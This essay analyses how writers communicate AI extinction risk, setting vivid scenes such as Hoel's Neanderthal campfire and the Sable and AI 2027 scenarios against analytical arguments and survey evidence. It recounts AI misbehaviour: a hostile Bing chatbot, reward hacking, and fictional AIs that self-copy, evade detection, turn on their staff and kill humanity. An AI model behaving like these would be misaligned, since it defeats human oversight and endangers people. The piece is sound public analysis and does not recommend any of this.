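# Vivid Stories and Analytical Arguments in Public Communication about AI Risk

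## The campfire scene and the argument inside it

Some researchers and writers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they try to convince the public of this existential risk. The risk usually involves a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the usual sequence, in which narrow AI is inferior to humans, artificial general intelligence (AGI) briefly matches them, and superintelligence comes last. Anyone who warns about superintelligence has to describe something the audience has never encountered.

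People communicate AI risk in two broad ways. Vivid framing presents a claim through a concrete scene, image, analogy or named person, so that the audience can picture it. Analytical argument states the premises, evidence and inferences behind a claim, so that a reader can check them one by one. People who worry about AI disagree about which persuades more, and about whether a picture that moves an audience is likely to be true.

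A scene by Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, is a compact example of vivid framing. A tribe of Neanderthals invites some *Homo sapiens* into its camp. The hosts offer food and a place by the fire, sure that nothing bad will come of it, and look forward to the advances in hunting the newcomers will bring. Hoel ends the scene without describing the tribe's fate because readers already know that no Neanderthals are left.

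### The essay and its occasion

The scene takes up three sentences of *I am Bing, and I am evil*, an essay Hoel published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, in mid-February 2023. Microsoft had just released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and users were posting screenshots of strange and hostile replies. In one, the chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, ordered a user to accept the wrong time of day and to obey it as a master. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2023), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, recounts how the journalist Kevin Roose got the chatbot to describe what its "shadow self" might do without its controls.

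Hoel wrote that Sydney lacked the coherence and intelligence to threaten the world, and he conceded in a footnote that some of the screenshots might be hoaxes. But he was alarmed that a large company, in order to show off a demo, had released a system that behaved like this. He placed AI third in a series of threats to the species, after nuclear weapons and climate change. He found the record on those two mildly encouraging because he thought collective action had kept both within bounds, if only just.

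Unusually for an essay of this kind, he then declined to rest his case on the standard thought experiments. "I'm not 100% confident in any such thought experiment," he wrote of the arguments about runaway superintelligence. He pointed out that early worries about nuclear weapons and the climate also involved feedback loops that might ignite the atmosphere or turn Earth into Venus, and that the threats were real even though the specifics stayed in dispute. The precedent also gives some support to skeptics, since the atmosphere did not catch fire. He Instead drew his argument from prehistory. By his count, nine human species existed 300,000 years ago, and only one is left.

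Richard Coyne, who writes about technology and media, retold the scene a few months later with "a few" *Homo sapiens* at the fire and filled in the outcome that Hoel had left to the reader. He called it an "imaginative analogical scenario". In retellings, the hosts easily become earlier human species in general, but Hoel's hosts are all Neanderthals. The other species appear a little earlier in his essay.

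Just before the scene, Hoel gives his "simplest stance on AI safety", which is that corporations do not get to decide whether humanity has competitors, because creating a competitor carries huge unknown risks. Following that claim, the campfire scene both suggests what might happen to humans and makes the people building AI for profit look like foolish hosts. Hoel wanted to move readers to activism through panic, and wrote, "Right now, you don't need a plan. You just need to panic." In his view, people cannot deal with a threat to the whole species unless they get worked up about it and imagine the worst.

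In Cold Takes' *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky analyzed the same episode quite differently. He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own. He thought it might have had less of the training that makes a chatbot polite, which could be easy to fix. He saw not even a remote risk of global catastrophe from Bing itself, but he thought it illustrated how companies were racing to build ever bigger systems. Karnofsky's worry overlaps a good deal with Hoel's, but he states each claim separately and says how sure he is, so a reader can reject his guess about training and still accept his point about the race.

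### Stories on EconTalk

Hoel took his case to a wider audience on 3 April 2023, as the guest of the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023). Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) quotes his remark that things vastly more intelligent than you are hard to understand and predict, and that people who quite like the wildlife next door will still "build a parking lot over it at a heartbeat and they'll never know why". In this analogy, people harm the animals out of indifference rather than hatred, and the animals cannot understand what is happening to them.

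Roberts returned to the subject that June in an EconTalk episode (2023) with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. By then Roberts had interviewed several people on both sides. He named Hoel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, as the most worried of his early guests. He found both "very provocative" but did not say that they had convinced him. He said he was more worried than a year earlier, but not scared.

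His reason applies directly to scenes like the campfire. Roberts argued that AI poses a danger of extinction only if it is able to destroy humanity and in some sense wants to. He could more or less follow how a system might run amok, but he thought the people worried about AI had failed to explain why it would want to destroy humanity, and that they too often fell back on the claim that smarter things treat less smart things badly. Someone on Twitter had compared humans to mice, whose welfare most people care little about. Roberts answered that the world is full of mice, perhaps more than there were a century ago, although many people would be glad to see them gone.

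Mowshowitz replied that the mice survive because people have no practical way to remove them at a price they would accept. He thought New York City would wipe out its rats and mice if it had a cheap method that did no damage to the rest of the ecosystem. People would do this because the mice use things that people want for other purposes, not because they hate mice. This is a fair answer about capability, and it changes what Roberts's "interest" has to mean, since a conflict over resources would be enough. It does not show that an AI would have such a conflict with humans, but Mowshowitz argued for that separately. He said that people find it useful to give AI systems goals, that a system with a goal will look for the information and tools it needs, and that from there it is a small step to needing more money.

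Late in the conversation, Roberts and Mowshowitz discussed what form a convincing case should take. The economist Tyler Cowen had been on the programme in May and, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), had asked the worriers for a more convincing case. Mowshowitz understood Cowen to want a formal model like those of climate science. Roberts was content with a narrative, but he thought both sides needed better ones, and he asked for "stories and logic, not formalism". He thought people could believe a narrative because it resembled an earlier one that had turned out to be plausible or, better, because it fitted this particular and very different case.

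The campfire scene resembles the past, but Hoel's three sentences don't fit it to the particulars of AI. Mowshowitz made a similar demand for specifics when he asked how far a narrative consists of "gears", meaning details about how one part leads to the next.

### The scene as premises and a conclusion

Without the fire and the food, something like the following argument remains.

1. *Homo sapiens* was more capable than the other human species it met.
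2. *Homo sapiens* displaced those species, and did so because it was more capable.
3. AI systems may become more capable than humans.
4. What happened between more and less capable human species is a fair guide to what would happen between AI systems and humans.
5. Therefore, AI systems may displace humans.

A shorter version is more familiar: a more capable species displaced less capable ones, AI may become more capable than humans, so humans may be displaced. But the shorter version is not valid as it stands. If Neanderthals died out for some reason unrelated to the abilities of *Homo sapiens*, then their end has no bearing on AI, which is why premise 2 needs its "because". And even if superior ability did finish them off, that is a fact about two kinds of primate, and it takes premise 4 to carry it over to software. (Whether the comparison with earlier species is sound is a question for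 evidence about both prehistory and AI.)

Hoel puts surprisingly little of this into the scene itself. He says that a tribe offers a welcome and expects to gain from it, which is not one of the listed premises. The only listed premise he states is the fourth, in the words "It's like". He only implies the displacement and its cause, through the irony of hosts who are certain that all will be well.

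Elsewhere in The Intrinsic Perspective he writes more explicitly that the other human species are all dead and that "we almost certainly killed them", dismissing the disagreement among scholars as quibbling. A few lines later he allows that there may have been no war and that *Homo sapiens* perhaps just hunted better and filled the niche. This concession does not weaken his argument much, because Premise 2 requires displacement through greater capability, and being out-hunted is a form of displacement. As evidence for the rise of AI, he cites models that already beat the average person on tests of reasoning. He also adds a point with no counterpart in the campfire scene, which is that software can copy itself, so one escaped system could soon become a million.

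The scene doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is or what the AI's goals would be, and a reader needs both to judge the risk. The conclusion uses the word "may", which could mean a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten. Hoel speaks of a "possible future" and of years, decades or centuries, so a reader could accept every step and still see no cause for panic. The scene also casts *Homo sapiens* as the newcomer in place of the AI. Readers know what people want from a valley with game in it, so they can supply the motive without noticing. Roberts's complaint about the missing "interest" applies fully here.

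The campfire scene and plainer versions of the doom argument both assume that being smarter leads to being in control, but the known fate of the Neanderthals makes this step harder to notice in the scene. A critical essay from the Social Science Research Council summarises the argument without the prehistory, roughly as follows: current systems are about as smart as people with doctorates, someone will eventually build one that is smarter than the smartest human, and great upheaval will follow as the new systems dwarf humanity. The step from intelligence to control is easy to see in this version, and the critic attacks it directly, calling the imagined superintelligence a "quasi-magical entity".

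Hoel's scene also supports an argument about prudence, which may be the stronger of the two. The hosts take a risk that they cannot assess and could not undo, and they do it for better hunting. Even if disaster is unlikely, the risk is unwise because the loss would be total and the gain modest. This is why Hoel insists that companies are creating rivals for the sake of "a slightly superior search bar". The argument depends on how large the gain is and what refusing it would involve. Cowen, for one, objects that the worriers are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will also think that Hoel understates the benefit.

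### A family of analogies

Many writers have told similar stories, in which a weaker creature's situation shows humans what they might face. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls his version the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions. In another common version, an ant hill stands where a skyscraper will be built. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI to an alien species, and in one fable a council of chimpanzees votes to create humans. The campfire scene reminded Coyne of stories in which humanity welcomes visitors from space and ends up ruled by them.

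These stories make different points. The ants neither made the builders nor invited them, so the ant hill story is about indifference and contains no advice for the ants. The chimpanzees and the Neanderthals have a choice, so their stories are about folly. In Hoel's version, the two parties are also close relatives and nearly equals. A small difference between them decides the outcome, which makes the threshold for danger look low.

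Vincent Conitzer, who also uses ants, explains why writers on this subject need analogies. He wants to show that a superintelligent AI would have options no human could have dreamed of, but a human author can't give an example of one, because if he could think of it, it wouldn't qualify. So Conitzer asks how ants might have tried to align humans with their interests. Readers know what humans can do, so they can see what the ants would have overlooked. William Golding's 1955 novel *The Inheritors*, by contrast, stays inside the heads of a small group of Neanderthals who meet *Homo sapiens* and, according to glia.ca's *The Inheritors*, describes the newcomers' technology only as the Neanderthals see it, without understanding. The reader has to guess what is going on. Golding wasn't writing about AI, but he gives a better sense than Hoel does of what it might be like to be the less capable party.

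The same form of argument can also support an optimistic conclusion. According to Mowshowitz on EconTalk, Cowen has suggested that humans may end up relating to AIs as dogs relate to humans, and that dogs train their owners about as much as their owners train them. Dogs have done well from living with a more intelligent species. Mowshowitz asked in reply why that arrangement holds between dogs and people, and whether the same conditions would hold with AI. He was right to ask, and the same question applies equally to the Neanderthal comparison. People can pick whichever animal suits their conclusion, so deciding which comparison is right requires a separate argument for premise 4.

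Hoel has since moved on to other images. He titled a post of 15 September 2026 in *The Intrinsic Perspective* "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment", after the airliner whose passengers fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001, and used the subtitle to call for a ban on smart machines making smarter machines. Unlike the Neanderthals at their fire, who suspect nothing, the passengers knew what was coming and acted, so a reader who accepts the new comparison has a part to play.

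### Reasoning, emotion and character

The distinction between vivid framing and analytical argument is much younger than the theory of persuasion. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle recognised three means of persuasion: the reasoning in the speech, the emotion it stirs in the audience, and the character the speaker displays. Later writers often use his Greek terms for them, *logos*, *pathos* and *ethos*. A single message can use all three.

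Hoel's essay appeals to emotion, reason and character. It describes "you and your children" coughing to death from engineered pathogens. But Hoel also reasons, sometimes carefully. He argues that society could contain AI because only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, and he borrows George Orwell's idea that the atom bomb would have had very different effects had it been as cheap as a bicycle. He also gives wary readers some reason to trust him by mentioning his doctoral work on the neuroscience of consciousness, admitting doubts about the usual thought experiments, and adding a note rejecting violence.

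Karnofsky's post, by contrast, consists mostly of reasoning, and he builds trust mainly through candour, as when he labels a guess about Bing's training "zero-inside-info". Yet he too uses an image for the point he most wants readers to remember, that companies are racing to build bigger and bigger "digital brains". The difference between vivid framing and analytical argument is therefore one of emphasis, and most real messages about AI risk fall somewhere between Hoel's essay and a bare list of premises.

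## The case for vivid framing

People who favour scenes and stories usually agree that premises matter. But they think that premises about superintelligence, on their own, give most audiences nothing to picture, and that people tend to ignore dangers they can't picture.

### Picturing something without precedent

Darren McKee, who wrote a book about superintelligence for general readers, believes that many disagreements about AI stem from differences in what people can imagine. In *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he explained that people often judge whether an event is plausible by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. People who wonder whether a financial crash could happen again can remember 2008, but no AI system has ever taken control, so they have no example to recall and go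 from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't be so". McKee thinks most people see this mistake once someone points it out but don't routinely check themselves for it, and a vivid scene can help by giving them the example they lack.

McKee's evidence is the 2020 pandemic. He says The Economist's annual guide to the year ahead, published in late 2019, did not mention a pandemic, although epidemiologists had long warned that one would come eventually. This is a good example of informed people failing to foresee something foreseeable. It is weaker evidence that a vivid picture would have helped, since the public had already watched plenty of films about deadly plagues. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, also said a pandemic prevention specialist had told him that interest and funding had already fallen again, even though everyone had lived through a pandemic.

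Stories also hold people's attention. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years of AI, said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read all the way through. This matters because an argument with several premises does little to persuade a reader who stops partway through.

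The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem, perhaps without meaning to, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He takes the danger seriously, thinks most people have heard only scraps of the case for it, and wants the public to get a full presentation. Yet he could not bring himself to go through that case in depth, because it felt "boring and pointless". He gave it one paragraph and then quoted a parable at several times the length. (Part of his boredom must come from having heard the argument so often, which a newcomer has not.)

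A listener may also follow an argument without understanding what it would mean in practice. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, faced this problem in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). When Greenberg asked him for the basic argument, Soares replied that developers grow AI systems rather than crafting them, that such systems may end up with strange drives, and that very smart ones would rearrange the world for their own purposes, killing people as a side effect. He then called this "maybe too abstract an answer" and listed five questions people might start from, including how the AI would kill us.

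McKee has met the same demand from people outside the field, and he sympathises with it. He says that telling them the machine will be smarter than everyone and can do anything doesn't help them understand its power. He sometimes compares the situation to chess, where he would certainly lose to the best program but can't say by which moves. The comparison rightly suggests that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the route to it, but it doesn't explain how the AI would win, and McKee admits that it doesn't satisfy everyone.

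Another of McKee's examples works better. Researchers speak of "reward hacking" when an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. McKee compares this to a host who runs out of time before a party and stuffs the mess into a closet, so the flat looks clean but isn't. Readers can understand the term from this example without first having to accept a prediction.

Audiences who ask for something concrete don't always want a description of how people would die. A detailed account of an engineered virus would answer the question on Soares's list, but it would not address Roberts's complaint on EconTalk about the missing motive.

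Sabine Roeser, a philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, defends emotion more for its moral value than for its power to attract attention. Experts often express a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Two risks can be equal by that measure even if one falls on people who chose it and profit from it, and the other on people who were never asked. Roeser argues that feelings such as sympathy and indignation can alert people to such differences, so experts who dismiss the public's emotions may be dismissing moral insight. She also holds that people can reflect on an emotion and find it mistaken, as they can with any other judgment.

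Hoel's essay fits Roeser's account well. His anger at a company that risks human survival for a slightly better search bar is about consent and fairness, and a reader who feels nothing at the campfire scene may have missed that. But anger isn't evidence of how probable the disaster is, since a person can rightly resent an imposed risk and still misjudge its probability by a factor of a hundred. Roeser's argument therefore supports vivid framing much more as a way to convey what is at stake than as a way to convey what will happen.

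### Parables and an extinction story

Soares and Yudkowsky use stories throughout *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The first part gives the argument, the second tells a story of extinction, and the third discusses what to do. Every chapter opens with a parable, as Miller (2025) notes in *Book Review*, a hostile review that also opens with one.

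In the parable that Alexander quotes, gods play a game in which each sponsors a kind of creature. Two million years ago, the hominid-god announces that he has nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. When the hominid-god predicts that they will walk on the Moon, the redwood-god asks where in their bodies the rocket fuel will come from, since thinking won't lift them into orbit. Readers know about the Moon landings, so they can see the other gods' mistake, which is to look for every ability in the body and forget that a clever animal can build what it doesn't have. The parable illustrates the premise that intelligence can make up for physical powers that seem essential. It is a reply to people who ask what harm a computer program could do without hands.

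However, the parable relies on hindsight. The bacteria-god says that brains have not been much of an advantage in billions of years of play, and he is right on the evidence he has. Readers side against him because they know how the game turned out, but nobody yet knows how AI will turn out.

A second set of stories in the book comes closer to an argument. In these, makers train an imaginary chatbot called Mink to keep users chatting, and it then becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight around the clock. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example and then add complications. Mink might prefer artificial chat partners, in which case it has no use for humans and kills them. Certain meaningless strings of text might satisfy it more than any conversation, much as opioids can satisfy people more than normally rewarding activities. Or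 it might prefer angry partners to happy ones, for no reason anyone could have predicted. Alexander reads the series as a way to reinforce the book's central comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but produced creatures who invented contraception.

Because each version changes only one thing from the last, a reader can say which version stops being believable and why. Someone might accept that training produces odd preferences but doubt that Mink could ever cage anybody. The stories are lurid, but unlike Hoel's scene, they are laid out almost like a list of premises.

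The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a long story about an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for the cures. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction", and that stories can be compelling "in ways that dry reason cannot". They add in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, that the story illustrates how the future could go and ties together the abstract arguments of the first part. They say that some people find the danger far more real once they have vividly imagined one path to ruin, but that the case ultimately rests on the arguments in the first part.

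So they officially give the story a supporting role. They say they set it close to the present because that was easier to write. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from the same set of answers, they say they also chose an especially slow and comprehensible path. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would seem implausible in a story, and conclude that theirs is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". This is an odd admission about a story meant to persuade, because a reader who finds Sable convincing is responding in part to choices they made to make it convincing.

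They answer that almost all paths end in the same place, so the path hardly matters. One story can't establish that, and they acknowledge that ten or a hundred would be more persuasive. But even a hundred would be a selection by two people who already believed the conclusion. Their challenge to sceptics is more useful. They invite sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories depend on an AI that is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A sceptic who tries this will at least learn which of the two assumptions she has been making.

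The makers of the video series AI in Context have retold the Sable scenario on video. They explain in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they had 40 minutes for both the plot and the book's core arguments. They cut or simplified several events and made Sable more like the AI systems people already use.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, has a different declared purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but bungle many tasks. An invented company, OpenBrain, then uses its systems to speed up its own research. The story advances several months at a time until the end of 2026, then month by month. In January 2027,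 OpenBrain's safety team finds that its newest system might be able to copy itself onto other servers and evade detection if it escaped. A panel beside the text shows figures for computing power, revenue and other quantities as the reader scrolls.

China steals the system, the race gets closer, and by late 2027 the AI far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that it is working against them. The story then has two endings, depending on whether a committee of officials and company leaders decides to slow down. In one, they race on, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills most or all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down for a few months, adopt a safer design and, with some luck, keep control.

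*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation or exhortation. Its writers found most claims about the future frustratingly vague and wanted to make claims that others could dispute and later check. Kokotajlo contrasted the scenario with fiction in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. He said that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, which makes it dangerous to learn from, and that Alexander's rewriting changed the prose but not the forecast. Lifland is more open about wanting to reach a wide audience. He thinks Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success, which would mean that accuracy alone did not bring in the readers.

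Kokotajlo also argues that writing a concrete scenario teaches the writer something, a benefit separate from persuading readers. While preparing *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues ran war games, and in one of them the players had advanced AI build a reliable lie detector. Two rival governments could then check whether each other's leaders meant to keep a treaty. The president also used the device to test his own staff for loyalty, and the game turned into a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about this until it happened. Lifland recalls that they tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had much longer than a few months to solve the technical problem, but could not make the politics believable. They learned from that failure what they thought a good outcome would require.

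The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to happen as described. Greenberg made this point to McKee in 2023, saying that a specific picture of an AI calamity is very likely to be wrong and critics can fairly attack it, while a vague one leaves people with abstractions they can't imagine. Kokotajlo accepts that the chance of events unfolding exactly as in *AI 2027* is extremely small. Lifland says, for example, that the team forced itself to name a specific goal for its AI, although the team gave that goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

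Kokotajlo hoped that other people would write rival scenarios, so readers would see a branching tree instead of a single path. His team held a contest and received about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario drew far more attention than he had expected, at roughly the 90th percentile of his predictions, and that many readers rightly concluded that powerful AI could arrive quickly. But he was disappointed by how little good work others built on it. Some readers also fixed on the year in the title, and in November 2025 the team had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates were later. Alexander had already suggested, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that people treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Careful readers could find these qualifications, but others saw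 only the one date and sequence of events in the title and story.

### Extinction or everyday harm

Advocates of concreteness also disagree about which danger to make concrete. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause extinction and want policies to prevent it, but think extinction is the wrong thing to talk to the public about. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and at the Centre for Future Generations, which also published a summary of the paper. These are advocacy and campaign organisations, and the authors start from the view that they need to mobilise people.

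They argue that years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and propose three psychological barriers to explain this. First, people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders provoke anxiety, and people defend themselves by minimising the message or holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then attract attention but be easy to dismiss. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so the rapid self-improvement in *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. Third, people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

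Lifland thinks a scenario makes the danger feel real, while Trippenbach and colleagues think the same scenario makes it feel unreal. Neither has measured this effect. Lifland is relying on how people received his own work, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred the barriers from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

*The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war that they count as a success in mobilising the public, is also a problem for the first barrier, fear of death. They reply in a footnote that viewers already knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a reasonable defence of the third barrier, the lack of personal reference points. But a film about nuclear war reminds people of death at least as forcefully as a book about AI does, so if the film mobilised the public, fear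 of death can't be the whole obstacle.

Direct evidence comes from a survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 short messages written for the study, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to make trade-offs, whereas a rating scale would let them call everything important.

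Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored highly, with little variation among them. Existential risk came last. The abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The survey shows only that Americans, given a choice of short messages, said those about work and children would move them more than those about extinction. The method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme may still persuade many people, and people who say a message would make them sign a petition may not sign one. Trippenbach and colleagues also complicate the result for work, the top-ranked theme, with their finding from focus groups that people seldom connect worries about their own jobs with politics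 and often see retraining as their own responsibility.

The study also did not compare stories with arguments. It used messages of similar length, none of which could do what a book-length parable or a month-by-month scenario does. It concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation. One mental-health message told a story, with a speaker whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, and it performed so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. A vivid line about an unfamiliar experience can evidently fail, but one line is a weak test of storytelling.

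They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Some 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But the authors also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the public does not seem indifferent to the larger danger, and these figures give little reason to favor everyday themes. The authors have better evidence that people rank AI low among the problems they want solved.

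Their most striking example of a message that drew wide public attention is a story about a real person. Google searches for AI regulation stayed near zero, they say, until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" had peaked around the time of a public statement by AI experts in 2023 but remained very low. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political action. They also write that such stories can raise AI's political importance regardless of how common the harms are, which will worry anyone who thinks stories work equally well for false claims.

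Alexander reports that MIRI's staff think people are tired of messages polished by focus groups and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly and without hedging. Trippenbach and colleagues hope instead that anger over everyday harms will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that the effort could stall at age limits for chatbots. MIRI wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable, and parents who campaign for safer chatbots have no particular reason to ask for that.

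## The case for leading with argument and evidence

Some people who fear superintelligence distrust stories about it, as do many who think the fear is baseless. Both groups want speakers to put premises and evidence first and to use stories, if at all, as illustrations.

### Warnings from people who fear AI

Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares opens every chapter with a parable, but his 2007 blog post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, warned against learning from fiction. When he brought up advanced AI, he wrote, people usually asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They knew these were inventions, but they still went on to discuss the possibilities a screenwriter or novelist had chosen, even though no evidence favored those possibilities over others.

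Writers pick events that make a good story. Yudkowsky, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, noted that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out, because they would be dull, even though this may be more likely than human heroes beating an army of robots. He also thought that stories can't express uncertainty, and illustrated this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship with a titanium sword (30% probability) or an iron crowbar (20%). A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one. Lifland and his colleagues did this in *AI 2027* when they gave the AI a particular goal, even though they thought their guess was probably wrong.

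Neanderthals existed and died out, so Hoel's scene isn't fictional evidence in the plainest sense. But he made up the invitation that makes the hosts look foolish. A reader who concludes that Neanderthals caused their own extinction by being hospitable got that idea from Hoel rather than from archaeology.

Yudkowsky's later storytelling is consistent with his warning if readers treat the Sable story as he and Soares ask, as an illustration of arguments made elsewhere. His own post gives some reason to doubt that they will, because he thought films influenced people even when they knew they were watching fiction.

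Alexander made a more general case in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He was answering the journalist Tim Harford, who had written about how often facts fail to change minds. Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right. Narrative, rhetoric and violence are symmetric, because they work for any side that is good at them. A talented film-maker can make a moving documentary for a true cause or a false one, so people who win with documentaries have shown only that they had the better film-maker. This should worry anyone who wants to restrain AI companies, because the companies can presumably afford very good film-makers.

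Alexander's distinction depends on the audience. If listeners can't tell a sound inference from a slick one, argument gives the truth no advantage either, and most people can't check a claim about how AI training works. Stories also aren't all equally available to both sides. The press could report Adam Raine's death only because it happened. The distinction is better read as a matter of degree, in which a message favors the truth to the extent that its audience can easily check it, whether or not it contains a story.

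### Sceptics who ask for the evidence

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, applies Yudkowsky's old complaint to the whole subject of extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he calls extinction a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because films have bombarded them with it for years. He compares it to aliens landing tomorrow, which could also end humanity but which nobody worries about. Kaplan may well be right that many people got the idea from films, but that doesn't settle whether it is true. Novelists, for example, wrote about Moon rockets long before anyone built one.

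Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, makes a more specific complaint in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Yudkowsky had compared humans to ants under a future skyscraper. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky went straight to why a superintelligence would be bad news and never explained how anyone would build one. Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour discussing fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why he thought anyone could clone one.

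Newport also has a theory of how the step went missing. For years, he says, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others reasonably asked what would happen if a rogue AI existed. After ChatGPT came out, many of them began to ask what would happen when it existed, without justifying the change. When pressed, he says, they answer that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because it doesn't explain how to build the first of these AIs.

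Newport's argument against loose analogies itself relies on a loose analogy. A safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replied in the comments that Newport had left out the important facts. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, disagreed only about how soon it would happen, and the field's founders thought it might kill everyone, the researcher argued, then people certainly should give talks about fences. The researcher also asked Newport to say whether he thought superintelligence was impossible or just distant, since people plan 20 years ahead for retirement and roads without proof of what will happen.

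Later events have also weakened Newport's evidence. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos, but in 2026 OpenAI's systems broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. His demand is still fair to make of the ant hill and campfire stories, because neither explains where the more capable party comes from.

In *In Defense of Superintelligence*, the blogger Dotterrer answers a podcast in which Newport went through the same interview. Newport had summarized Yudkowsky's case in three steps: people can't control current AI, a more powerful AI won't care enough about humans, and so everyone dies. Dotterrer accepts this as a fair if simplified summary, so the two can argue about the steps. Newport says that current systems are unpredictable rather than uncontrollable, since a program that guesses the next word has no intentions. Dotterrer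 replies that intentions don't matter, because a chess program steers the board towards a win whether or not it wants anything. Dotterrer's argument is stronger, but it settles only the first step. The images of the ants and the skyscraper would not have helped them find this point of disagreement.

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel (2025) concludes that the problem goes beyond a missing step, because each side offers a worldview, a set of assumptions, evidence, predictions and values that fit together into one story. From outside, it is hard to notice that one part is faulty, so the whole looks more plausible than it is. Samuel found many of the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "alarmingly compelling", and then found the opposing view, that AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt, compelling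 too. She is trained in philosophy and can usually weigh two arguments against each other, but here she could see only one at a time, as with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit.

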